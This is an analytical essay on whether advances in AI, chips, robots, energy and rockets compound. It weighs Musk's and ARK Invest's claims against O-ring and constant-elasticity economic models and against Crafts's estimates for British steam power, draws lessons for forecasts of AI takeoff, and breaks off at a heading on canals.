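# Do simultaneous advances in separate technologies compound? The historical record and what it implies for AI takeoff forecasts

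## What does it mean to say that technologies compound?

Investors, consultants and some technologists use the term "technological convergence" for a period in which several technologies mature at about the same time and people start to combine them. Today their list usually includes artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips, robots, batteries and other energy technology, and reusable rockets. They often also make the stronger claim that progress in the separate fields compounds, and that together these advances will cause a sudden break in the pace of technical and economic change.

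Whether technologies compound matters for forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and affects research and the economy. Takeoff could be quick if advances in AI, chips, power supplies and robots all speed one another up, but it could be slow, at least outside software, if progress in each is held back by the others.

In finance, "compound" means that interest earns interest, so a sum grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. People who say that technologies compound generally mean more than this, and they do not all mean the same thing.

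### What the advocates claim

Elon Musk has made the boldest version of the claim. On 2 February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX announced that it had bought his AI company xAI, and Musk called the result a "vertically integrated innovation engine on (and off) Earth" (Fortune, 2026). In an interview with John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel on the podcast Cheeky Pint, released the same week, he said that humanoid robots like Tesla's Optimus, which is still in development, will improve by "three things that are growing exponentially multiplied by each other recursively". The three are digital intelligence, the capability of AI chips, and electromechanical dexterity, meaning how well the robot moves its hands and joints. Musk also wants to put AI data centres in orbit, which he said requires humanoid robots, real-world AI and rockets that can carry a million tons to orbit each year.

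Musk's sentence contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. "Multiplied" means a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of the three factors. "Recursively" means robots will build more robots, so their output adds to the means of production.

ARK Invest, an American fund manager that sells investors a stake in what it calls disruptive innovation, has argued along these lines for years. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Brett Winton (2019) named five "platforms": AI, DNA sequencing, robotics, energy storage and blockchain (the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies). *Big Ideas 2023* (2023) goes further and raises the prospect of "super-exponential" growth, defined in a footnote as growth faster than any exponential function. In a talk on the 2026 edition, *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, Winton predicted that real economic growth would average more than 7% a year over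 the second half of the decade, against roughly 3% over the previous 125 years.

ARK also publishes its own estimates of convergence. Its analysts score how much each technology could raise the market value of another, with a score of 1 standing for a tenfold increase. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026* (2026) reports that a summary of these links, "Convergence Network Strength", rose 35% in 2025. Because the scores are estimates of future value, the rise reflects a change in ARK's expectations, which can be large. In 2023 ARK ranked reusable rockets last of fourteen technologies in sensitivity to progress elsewhere, with a score of 0.2, or about 60% more market value. Three years later it thought that AI chips could raise demand for rockets sixty-fold over its existing model. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the main change between them was the new idea of putting data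 centres in orbit, which nobody had yet done at scale.

The World Economic Forum uses "compounding" in a weaker sense. Its *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, describes three stages: technologies combine, the industries around them converge, and then benefits compound through "exponential adoption and cost reduction". Most of the detail is ordinary business economics. Firms spread development costs over more customers, learn from use, and gain from networks of partners. *8 technologies, '3Cs' and one new innovation paradigm* (Bheemaiah and Kuang, 2025) uses electric cars as its example. Battery costs fell by about 90%, charging networks spread, and regulation supported adoption. Falling costs in one technology and a growing market would account for much of that. But the Forum's diagram of the three stages also includes a "multiplicative enhancement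 of capabilities" and technologies that drive one another's maturity, which are separate and much stronger claims.

### The arithmetic of three exponentials

Suppose that each of Musk's three factors doubles every two years. (He gave no rate; this one is for illustration.) After two years their product is eight times as large, which is three doublings in 24 months, or one every eight months. In symbols, each factor grows as 2^(t/2), with t in years, and the product grows as 2^(3t/2).

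After ten years, each factor has grown 32-fold and the product 32,768-fold. But the product's growth rate stays constant, at about 183% every year. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, the product's line is steeper than each factor's but still straight. This doesn't meet ARK's definition of super-exponential growth, because a product of exponentials is itself exponential.

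The same rule applies when factors improve at different speeds, so their doublings per year add up. Doubling times of one, two and ten years give 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 doublings a year, or one every seven and a half months. The slow factor adds little, but the rule also assumes that it doesn't limit the gains from the others, which is a strong assumption to build into a forecast.

Simultaneous advances can produce one real change of pace. If chips and AI have each been doubling every two years while dexterity stood still, the product of the three doubles every 12 months. Once dexterity also starts doubling every two years, the product doubles every eight months. On a logarithmic chart, the line would become steeper at that point, then stay straight until another factor starts improving or an existing one stops.

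Factors do eventually stop growing. Musk said in the same interview that factory output always follows an S-curve, rising agonisingly slowly at first, then exponentially, then flattening towards a ceiling. He expected the curve for Optimus to be stretched out because almost none of its parts have an existing supply chain.

Musk's factors are also hard to multiply because dexterity and intelligence have no natural units, and doubling a test score need not double a robot's value to a factory. The factors overlap, too. Better chips are one reason AI improves, so multiplying "digital intelligence" by "chip capability" may count some of the same progress twice.

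### Four patterns under one word

In the simplest sense, technologies compound when their performance levels multiply. Economists call inputs complements when each becomes more valuable as the others improve. A better controller makes a robot's hand more useful, and a better hand makes the controller more useful. To establish that levels multiply, one would need to show that the whole machine's performance rose by about the product of the gains in its parts, while each part stayed on its earlier trend. Good performance after several inputs have improved is weak evidence, since one of them may account for nearly all of the gain.

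With thresholds, by contrast, a new product becomes possible only once several inputs are each good enough, and improvements short of that point have little visible effect. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026) cites the lithium-ion battery, which lighter materials and better battery chemistry together made practical. Small devices such as smartphones and wearables followed. Musk's case for orbital data centres also depends on a threshold. He estimates that a solar panel yields about five times as much power in space and needs no batteries, which makes the power about ten times cheaper. High launch costs cancel out that advantage, but it could be worth a great deal if launch becomes cheap.

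A threshold can cause a discontinuity, which here means a jump in a measured quantity equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. (ARK Invest's *Platforms Of Innovation* uses the word more loosely, for breakthroughs that cause sudden transformations, and cites electrification, telephones and the internal combustion engine.) If a threshold were the cause, the inputs would all improve smoothly while what people can do with them would jump. Such explanations are easy to construct in hindsight because almost any successful product needed several things to be ready, so the convincing evidence is a forecast, made beforehand, of which inputs were needed and at what levels. Even then, the date may be hard to predict. Electric cars existed in the late 19th century but stalled for decades because they lacked good batteries and networks for charging, manufacturing and maintenance, according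 to the preface to the World Economic Forum's 2026 report.

A spillover occurs when progress in one technology changes the rate of progress in another, which doesn't happen in either of the previous two patterns. A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, is used in many sectors and prompts further inventions in them, so it produces spillovers in many directions. A feedback loop occurs when a technology's spillovers eventually speed up its own progress.

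Feedback loops could produce super-exponential growth. Suppose a technology's first doubling takes two years, and each doubling improves the tools enough to cut the time for the next by a tenth. Ten doublings then take about 13 years instead of 20, and infinitely many would fit into 20 years. Physical limits would stop this well before then, but until they did, growth would be faster than exponential. Now suppose each doubling also takes more work than the last, by just enough to offset the better tools. The doubling time then stays at two years, and the loop only keeps growth from slowing down.

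Showing that a loop exists therefore settles little on its own, because its effect depends heavily on its strength. In ARK's 2023 network graph, a thick line runs from neural networks to self-driving vehicles, but only a thin one runs back, for the driving data that could improve the networks. One-off gains can also be mistaken for faster progress. ARK cites work in which Google researchers used neural networks to read long stretches of DNA, part of a line of improvements that cut errors by 59%. That is a large and useful improvement in sequencing accuracy. To conclude that the rate of improvement had increased, we would want to see errors keep falling faster in later years, and to rule out that sequencing companies had simply hired more people or spent more money.

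Musk's robots that build robots would be a feedback loop. In the interview, he guessed that the third version of Optimus could do 10–20% of the human work in a Tesla factory, maybe more, though he was unsure. If the robots did 20% and the other 80% still needed as many human hours per robot as before, the same workforce could make at most 25% more robots, however cheap and numerous the robots became. Musk expected Tesla to hire more people. The feedback loop would work fully only if the human share of the work fell close to zero.

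Those remaining human hours are a bottleneck, an essential input that improves slowly and so limits output however much the others improve. This is the fourth pattern, and it can cancel the gains from the other three. Suppose two of the three technologies in the earlier example double every two years for a decade while the third stands still. The whole improves 1,024-fold if their levels multiply, but not at all if the third is a strict bottleneck. Most real cases should fall between these extremes, depending on how easily people can substitute one input for another.

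Evidence of a bottleneck is often easy to find. The fast-improving inputs become cheap, but the final result hardly improves. Meanwhile buyers queue for the slow input, its price goes up, and it takes a growing share of total spending. Collison asked Musk whether land or copper would limit an economy of self-building robots. Musk conceded that the growth would not be infinite, and suggested a limit of something like a million times the present economy. His answer covers the final ceiling but not how fast copper mines can expand along the way. Elsewhere in the interview, Musk himself complains about a bottleneck, saying that chip output is soaring while electricity output outside China is nearly flat.

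The Forum's later work has moved a long way in this direction. Kuang and Bheemaiah, in *What technology convergence looks like in practice*, write that convergence at this stage "does not eliminate constraints; it moves them". Lithium-ion batteries removed the problem of weight but left the problems of heat, charging speed and the supply of critical materials. The 2026 report sensibly concludes from cases like this that a technology spreads when it removes a key bottleneck without creating another that is just as limiting. That rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that eight fields maturing together must produce an acceleration.

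### From better technology to faster growth

Claims about a break in the pace of change also need a measure that would show the break. For a whole economy, economists usually use growth accounting, which splits growth into the parts due to labour, capital and particular technologies, plus a remainder. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, with one percentage point due to more workers and another to more machines and buildings. The remaining percentage point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part that extra labour and capital do not explain. Economists treat TFP as the standard measure of technical progress, though it also includes errors in measuring everything else.

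ARK's forecast shows why the distinction matters. Winton expects part of the extra growth to come from an investment boom in data centres, robotaxis and robots, which would raise output while it lasted, whether or not productivity followed. Another part would come from work that households now do unpaid. In Winton's example, an American homeowner pays $2,600 a year for help around the house, while a humanoid robot would add $60,000 a year to the official statistics, largely by turning unpaid chores into a service with a price. He estimates that if 80% of households got such a robot within five years, that alone would lift annual growth from 2–3% to 5–6%. That may be right, but the growth would come from one product spreading quickly, and a good deal of it would be reclassified housework. It could happen without any technology having sped up another, so even 7% growth wouldn't show that technologies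 compound.

Takeoff forecasters also have to choose which quantity to measure. A forecaster who thinks that levels multiply can extend existing trends. Those trends are a poor guide to timing if there are thresholds, and a poor guide in general if there are strong feedback loops, since with such loops the past contains only the flat early part of the curve. The extreme case is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power stop growing. Within AI research, such a loop would have to run through software and experiments on existing chips. For the physical economy to take off in the same way, the loop would also have to run through mines, power stations and factories, and the slowest of those might determine when that happens.

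## When do improvements multiply, and when does the slowest input set the pace?

Economists have two standard ways to work out whether advances in several technologies will multiply or a bottleneck will cancel them. Michael Kremer's O-ring model shows how quality affects output when one mistake can ruin the product. The constant-elasticity production function shows how far a larger quantity of a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one.

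### Ten tasks that all have to go right

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the seal that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, making a product takes n tasks. Each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that survives that task on average. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who always does a slightly shabby job, or one who is perfect 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. Expected output is

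k^α × (q1 × q2 × … × qn) × n × B

where k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nothing goes wrong.

If capital is left aside and output is measured as a fraction of the maximum, ten tasks done at 0.9 each produce only 0.35, because the values multiply (0.9^10). Perfecting five of the tasks raises output to 0.59, and perfecting all ten raises it to 1. The first five improvements add 0.24 and the last five add 0.41, although every improvement is the same size. Perfecting a single task while the other nine stay at 0.9 adds only 0.04, while perfecting the last imperfect task adds 0.10.

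The gain from raising any one q is proportional to the product of all the others, so each improvement is worth more when the other tasks are done better. Kremer used this to explain why good workers end up together, giving Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie as an example. A firm whose staff rarely make mistakes has the most to lose from one careless recruit, so it bids the most for a careful one.

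Because the qualities of different tasks multiply, output falls by 75% if quality halves in two of them, say machine maintenance and accounting. The return to skill in every other task also falls by 75%, so people in those jobs have less reason to train, and the quality of their work slips too. A slow technology could create a bottleneck in the same way, by making it less worthwhile to invest in the technologies used with it.

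Quality can't go above 1, though, so the O-ring model gives only limited support to the idea of runaway multiplication. Raising the quality of ten tasks from 0.9 to 1 increases output 2.9-fold, after which quality can't improve further. But better quality also allows more complicated products. When Kremer let firms choose the number of steps, those with more reliable workers chose products with more of them, such as aircraft instead of textiles. A hundred-step product keeps about 0.003% of its value if each step has a quality of 0.9 and 90% if each has a quality of 0.999, which looks very much like a threshold that all hundred steps have to cross.

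### Four inputs, two of them standing still

Kremer assumed that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. With chips, electricity and labour, what matters is more often the quantity a firm has, and firms can usually substitute some of one for another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily they can do this. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, firms cut their relative use of it by about σ%. At σ = 0, firms use inputs in fixed proportions, like one bicycle frame to two wheels. At σ = 1, the share of spending on each input stays constant. Below 1, a scarce input takes a growing share of spending, because its price rises faster than its use falls.

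The constant-elasticity production function puts this into a formula:

Y = [w1·x1^((σ−1)/σ) + … + wn·xn^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output and each x is the amount of an input, both relative to their starting levels. Each w is an input's starting share of costs, and the shares add up to 1. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2011) treats the formula as a kind of average. At σ = 1 it is the geometric mean. At σ = 0.5 it is the harmonic mean, which leans towards the smaller numbers, and as σ approaches 0 it approaches the smallest number.

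Suppose production has four essential inputs, each a quarter of costs, and two improve tenfold while the other two don't improve. At σ = 0.5 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so we average 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 1 to get 0.55, and output rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times its starting level. At σ = 1 output rises by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2. If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, output doesn't rise. Multiplying the improvements together, as Musk does with his three exponentials, would give a hundredfold increase.

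Output as a multiple of its starting level, when some of the four inputs improve tenfold:

| | One improves | Two improve | Three improve | All four improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplication | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| σ = 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

When all four inputs improve equally, the gain in output doesn't depend on σ, because no input is scarce relative to the rest. At σ = 0.5, the first three improvements together roughly triple output, and the fourth more than triples it again. Complementarity therefore explains why improving all the inputs raises output so much more than improving only some of them. A long list of improving technologies is little use to a forecaster who doesn't know whether it omits an essential input.

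Improvements multiply when each factor scales everything the others produce. The tonnage a company launches in a year equals its number of rockets, times flights per rocket, times tons per flight, so if all three rise tenfold, the tonnage rises a thousandfold. Kremer's qualities multiply for the same reason. But a data centre needs all of its inputs together, so ten times the chips, power, buildings and technicians yields only ten times as many data centres, rather than the ten thousand times you would get by multiplying the four increases.

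The 1.8 at σ = 0.5 can also arise without any substitution between inputs. Suppose a product needs four steps in fixed proportions, each taking a quarter of the workforce, and two steps become ten times as productive. If workers can't change jobs, output doesn't rise, because the other two steps produce no more than before. If they can, the firm moves workers from the improved steps to the slow ones. Each unit then needs only 55% of the labour it used to, so output rises 1.8-fold, which is the harmonic mean of the four steps' productivity gains. This is a special case of a formula in Baqaee and Farhi (2019), *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, and Jones gets the same harmonic mean when an economy puts extra resources into its weak links. Moving workers can take time, though, because some jobs require retraining, and a software company can't retrain its spare programmers as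 electricians within a quarter.

### What if one input became unlimited?

The same function puts a ceiling on what any one input can contribute, however good it gets. Raising both sides of the formula to the power (σ−1)/σ turns the right-hand side into a sum with one term per input. In a competitive market, each term's share of that sum equals the input's share of costs, so if the improving input's current cost share is s, it supplies a fraction s of the sum and the other inputs supply 1−s.

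Let the improving input grow without limit. With σ below 1 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the input's term shrinks to zero and the sum falls to 1−s of its old value. Undoing the power gives

new output / old output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1/(1−s), where s is the share of costs that goes to the improved inputs. In the example with four inputs, the two that improved made up half of costs, so the ceiling is 2. A tenfold improvement in both already gives 1.8, and unlimited further improvement would add only another 10%.

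Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, apply the formula to AI. They put software at about 2% of GDP, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. If all cognitive work, which they put at a third of costs, became infinitely productive, the gain would be 50%. In terms of labour, a third of the workforce would be free to join the other two-thirds, so the slow tasks would have 50% more workers. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if this took a decade, it could add around five percentage points a year to growth (with compounding it is nearer four). After that the boost would end. The calculation holds the set of automated tasks fixed and ignores any effect on research. They drop both assumptions in their simulations of the future.

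The results are extremely sensitive to σ. If the inputs that make up the same third of costs become unlimited, output rises by 14% at σ = 0.25 and 3.4-fold at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1, output has no ceiling. Autor (2026) points out in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that a model of AI feedback loops by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek assumes σ = 1 across tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's 0.5 is also an assumption, taken from earlier research on how the economy has worked so far. Two forecasters who agree about everything AI will be able to do could still disagree enormously about growth if they assume different values of σ.

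### Small shocks and large ones

For small improvements, σ hardly matters. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that a small productivity gain in one industry raises the productivity of an efficient economy by the size of the gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If oil sales are 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% more productive, the economy's productivity rises by 0.02%. The calculation doesn't require knowing how supply chains fit together, because in a competitive economy the price of a good already reflects what one more unit is worth to its buyers.

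Baqaee and Farhi's paper starts by comparing Walmart with electricity production, which each had sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. By Hulten's rule, equal shocks to the two should do equal damage, yet losing half the country's electricity would surely be far worse than losing half of Walmart. The rule holds only for small changes, because a large one alters the sales share. When electricity is scarce, people will pay far more for it, so its share of spending rises sharply and each further loss does more damage than the one before.

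Baqaee and Farhi correct for this by accounting for the change in the share. A good approximation is to use the average of the shares before and after the shock. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) reports that oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. The average is about 5%, two and a half times the starting share. By Baqaee and Farhi's figures, the correction raises the estimated damage from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

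When inputs are complements, the correction makes the predicted losses from bad shocks larger and the predicted gains from good shocks smaller. In the earlier example of four equal inputs with σ = 0.5, if one input falls to a tenth of its old level and the others don't change, Hulten's rule with constant shares puts output at 56% of its starting level, while the full formula puts it at 31%. If that input instead rises tenfold, the rule gives a 1.8-fold gain and the full formula gives 1.3-fold.

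Technology forecasts risk the second error when they multiply an industry's present share of the economy by a very large expected improvement. The result is too large because the industry's share shrinks as its product becomes cheap. Spending shifts towards products that improve slowly, which economists call the Baumol effect. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift took 20 percentage points off cumulative American total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1948 and 2014.

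All of this applies between industries. Baqaee and Farhi note that the asymmetry tends to reverse within an industry, where one firm's product can often replace another's. For example, an excellent chip company can take over its competitors' customers, but it can't replace the electricity grid.

### A loop that runs out

Industries also buy from one another, which amplifies progress. In Jones's example, unproductive power stations make electricity expensive, which raises costs in banking and construction and so makes new dams harder to finance and build. Cheaper electricity would lower those costs and make new dams easier to build, which would make electricity cheaper still.

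About half of gross output goes back into production as intermediate goods, the things firms buy from other firms and use up. Each round of gains is therefore half the size of the last, and the rounds add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. More output also pays for more machines and buildings, which multiplies the effect by 3/2. The total multiplier is 3, and it works as an exponent. Doubling productivity in every industry eventually multiplies output by 2^3 = 8, compared with 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 when only capital responds.

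The feedback loop that turns a doubling of productivity into an eightfold gain looks a lot like the compounding that ARK and Musk describe, but it is weak in the sense that matters for takeoff. Once the rounds have played out, the economy is much richer and has stopped accelerating. The eightfold gain also requires productivity to double everywhere. Jones describes a would-be sock manufacturer in a poor country who has the instructions for making socks but may lack knitting machines, spare parts, thread or steady electricity. Better instructions would do very little to raise output without those inputs.

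Jones studied weak links as a possible explanation for why the richest countries are more than fifty times richer than the poorest. He reports that their effects were often smaller than one might have expected, partly because producers and consumers can find substitutes. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that one slow input will hold back the whole economy.

### Automating part of a job

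Workers can also respond to automation by reallocating their time. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's model, in which task qualities multiply, by adding a worker with a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks. In this model, when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

The newsletter post by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, models a worker who divides h hours equally among n tasks, so each task gets h/n hours. After the firm automates k of them, each remaining task gets h/(n−k) hours, and the quality of manual work rises in proportion to time. If the firm automates five tasks out of ten, the worker has twice as long for each of the others, so their quality doubles. Because task qualities multiply, output rises 32-fold (2^5) if the machines match the worker's old standard.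 Output would rise even if the machines were only slightly more than half as good as the worker had been.

The figure of 32 is not believable because it requires quality to keep rising in proportion to time. Kremer caps quality at 1, so five tasks at 0.9 could rise only to 1, which would lift output from 0.35 to at most 0.59. But the direction seems right for many jobs. For example, a consultant who can make slides in minutes can spend the afternoon with the client.

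In this model, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly. Partial automation can raise wages because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. The firm's incentive to automate those tasks is then strongest, because automating the last one saves the whole wage. One commenter on the newsletter post concluded that workers may become steadily more valuable and then abruptly lose their value.

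The gains from automation depend on which tasks are automated as well as how many. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in fixed proportions, where AI can run several neighbouring steps as one chain. Giving AI a step that people do better can be worthwhile if the step is in the middle of a chain. Automatable steps scattered through a workflow bring smaller gains than the same number side by side. Demirer and colleagues found that AI was more likely to carry out a step when it also carried out the neighbouring ones, so real automation seems to follow this pattern. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, attributes a similar result to learning. People keep doing some automatable tasks because the practice makes them better at related ones, so automating the first few tasks in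 a cluster adds little and finishing the cluster adds more.

### Can people redesign around a scarce input?

The calculations so far treat σ as constant, but it varies. When an input becomes expensive, users at first have little choice but to pay. With time, they can economise, find another supplier or design a product that needs less of it. If they do, σ rises, and a bottleneck that looks severe over one year could be minor over twenty.

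Evidence from Indian factories supports this. In the early 1990s, India cut its tariffs by different amounts for different goods, permanently changing the relative prices of materials. Peter and Ruane (2023), in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, used those changes to measure how factories switched between eight broad categories of material. They found that σ was well above 1 over the long run, but much lower over shorter periods or for temporary price changes. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the long-run σ at 4.3. At that value, improving two of four inputs tenfold would raise output about fivefold, compared with 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5.

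However, Peter and Ruane's 2022 version also reports elasticities below 1 between energy, materials and services. A factory can learn to replace one material with another more easily than it can learn to do without electricity. Substituting between chips, power, robots and skilled labour looks more like doing without electricity, so the figure of 4.3 probably shouldn't be used in a forecast about them.

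Germany had a more sudden test in the summer of 2022, when Russia cut off its gas. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann recall that one side of the debate had predicted economic collapse, while they had expected "substantial but manageable" costs. According to Brookings' summary of the paper, gas consumption fell by 20%, yet GDP grew by 2% in 2022, with a brief contraction of 0.5% in the last quarter and 0.1% in the next. GDP moves for many reasons, so these figures don't give a value for σ. But they are strong evidence against fixed proportions, under which 20% less gas would have meant 20% less of everything made with it. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that Moll and colleagues had been right, but stressed that such predictions assume governments leave price signals in place. Users who don't see the higher price have little reason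 to redesign anything.

Companies can also get around a bottleneck by making the scarce input themselves. Kremer gives the example of McDonald's in Russia, which arranged its own beef production because it could neither buy beef of the right quality locally nor import it. Musk's vertically integrated companies make their own inputs for the same reason. Kremer adds that such a firm has a longer production chain and becomes vulnerable to a breakdown anywhere along it. He also notes that markets may fail to clear bottlenecks in public goods such as electricity and transport.

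Jones and Tonetti already allow for part of this adjustment, because firms in their model can give more tasks to machines when labour is the scarce input. They argue that standard estimates of σ between capital and labour include this response, so the value for a fixed set of tasks should be lower. That lower value matters most over short periods, before firms have had time to reorganise. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that put σ between inputs well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, over the few years of a business cycle. Similarly low elasticities would apply during a takeoff lasting two or three years, unless AI also greatly shortened the time it takes to redesign a factory or extend a power grid.

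## Did steam, coal, iron and railways speed one another up?

Steam power in Britain is the standard historical example of technologies advancing one another. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, coal fuelled the ironworks, ironworkers made better engines, and engines on rails then carried coal and iron. This feedback loop was much slower than the one Musk expects from robots that build robots. On the best-known estimates, steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830, more than a century after the first working engine.

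### From mine pumps to locomotives

By 1700 British miners were digging below the water table, so their shafts kept flooding. One Warwickshire colliery used 500 horses to lift the water out, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018). Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger who built machines for mines, started experimenting with a steam-driven pump in 1700 and had one working by about 1712. Steam filled a cylinder and then condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down.

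Early Newcomen engines burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, according to *What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came*, a review of a book by the economic historian Robert Allen. Collieries could tolerate this waste because coal was cheap there. Few other businesses could, so most of the engines were in Britain, which had most of the mines, with Belgium and France next. Allen rejects the idea that other countries had not heard of the engine, which people called "the wonder technology of its day".

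Coal also changed ironmaking. In 1709 Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, and over the next eighty years or so British ironmasters largely gave up charcoal. Steam pumps helped them by letting miners reach deeper coal. But deeper seams cost more to work, so part of the pumps' benefit was probably to keep coal from getting more expensive, as in the earlier example where better tools only just offset harder problems.

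James Watt patented a more economical steam engine in 1769. It condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the main cylinder could stay hot, but it needed a closely fitting piston, which Newcomen's engine did not. Rosenberg's *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969) describes Watt's first cylinder, which was made of tin hammered against a block of hard wood, with felt, paper and oiled rags stuffed into the gaps. Rosenberg dates the engine's commercial usefulness from the mid-1770s, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore a cylinder accurately. Wilkinson was also one of Watt's first customers, and in 1776 he used a Watt engine to blow air into a blast furnace. Better ironworking had produced a better engine, which in turn helped to make iron.

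Watt's engines ran on low-pressure steam and were much too bulky to move themselves. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick built high-pressure engines that released their steam into the air, so they needed no condenser, air pump or heavy beam. They were compact and cheap to install, but burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*. Trevithick put one on rails in 1804. The locomotive therefore came from an engine with worse fuel efficiency, the usual measure of progress, and extrapolating that measure in the 1790s would not have predicted it.

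The first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 its railway capital was equal to 30% of GDP. These figures come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004). According to the same paper, steam engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour just before Watt, 12.5 with his design, 5 with high-pressure steam in the mid-19th century and 2 with very high-pressure steam in the early 20th.

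That is a fifteenfold improvement in about 140 years, or a halving of fuel use about every 35 years. A pound of good coal holds roughly five horsepower-hours of heat, so the engine that burned 30 pounds per horsepower-hour turned less than 1% of the heat into work, and the one that burned 2 pounds turned about 10%. Another fifteenfold gain was physically impossible because it would have required more energy than the coal contained.

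### What steam added to British growth

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to growth in output per worker. For each period, he added the growth in steam capital per worker, weighted by its share of national income, to the saving from cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. British users had about 9.66 million horsepower by 1910, so they saved nearly £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over the forty years, that saving comes to 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

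Steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year, on Crafts's estimates:

| | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The early totals are tiny because the industry was tiny, as Hulten's rule would suggest. From 1800 to 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.02% a year.

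Steam's contribution to growth in British labour productivity peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Allen points out in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that steam accounted for two-fifths of that growth between 1850 and 1870, while Crafts stresses that steam was never large enough to dominate. Both use the same estimate, that steam added 0.41 percentage points a year. This was two-fifths of the total because productivity was growing by only about 1% a year.

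### Why the gains came so late

Water wheels remained competitive with steam for decades. In 1830 Britain had about 165,000 horsepower of each. Steam power in a Manchester textile mill cost £20.4 per horsepower per year in both 1800 and 1830, so an owner with a good stream had little reason to switch.

Cornish engineers had meanwhile greatly improved the engine. Coal was very expensive in Cornwall, and by the early 1830s higher-pressure steam was saving its mines £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's mill owners didn't copy them because their own coal was cheap, the new engines cost more to install, and mills needed reliable power. High pressure began to pay in the mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. After 1850 physicists could explain why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers worked on it much harder. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell to £13.4 in 1850,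 £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

Fuel efficiency mattered even more at sea, because coal took up space that could have held cargo. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power in 1838, but ships of that period burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. That fell to 5 pounds by the early 1850s, about half that by 1870, and 1.25 pounds by 1914. In 1870 steamships were economical on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s they could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East, helped by cheap steel that made their hulls lighter. Each route became profitable at a different level of efficiency, so steamships spread across the oceans gradually over several decades.

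Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, twice the delay he gives for electricity in America. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

Crafts's estimates leave out spillovers into other industries, which is a serious gap when asking whether technologies sped one another up. He thinks these spillovers were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to become industrial centres. Later spillovers may have been much larger. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, supplied smoother power with less fuel and may have helped factories grow and cluster. Counting such effects would probably raise the late peak but barely change the early figures.

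### Could canals have replaced the railways?

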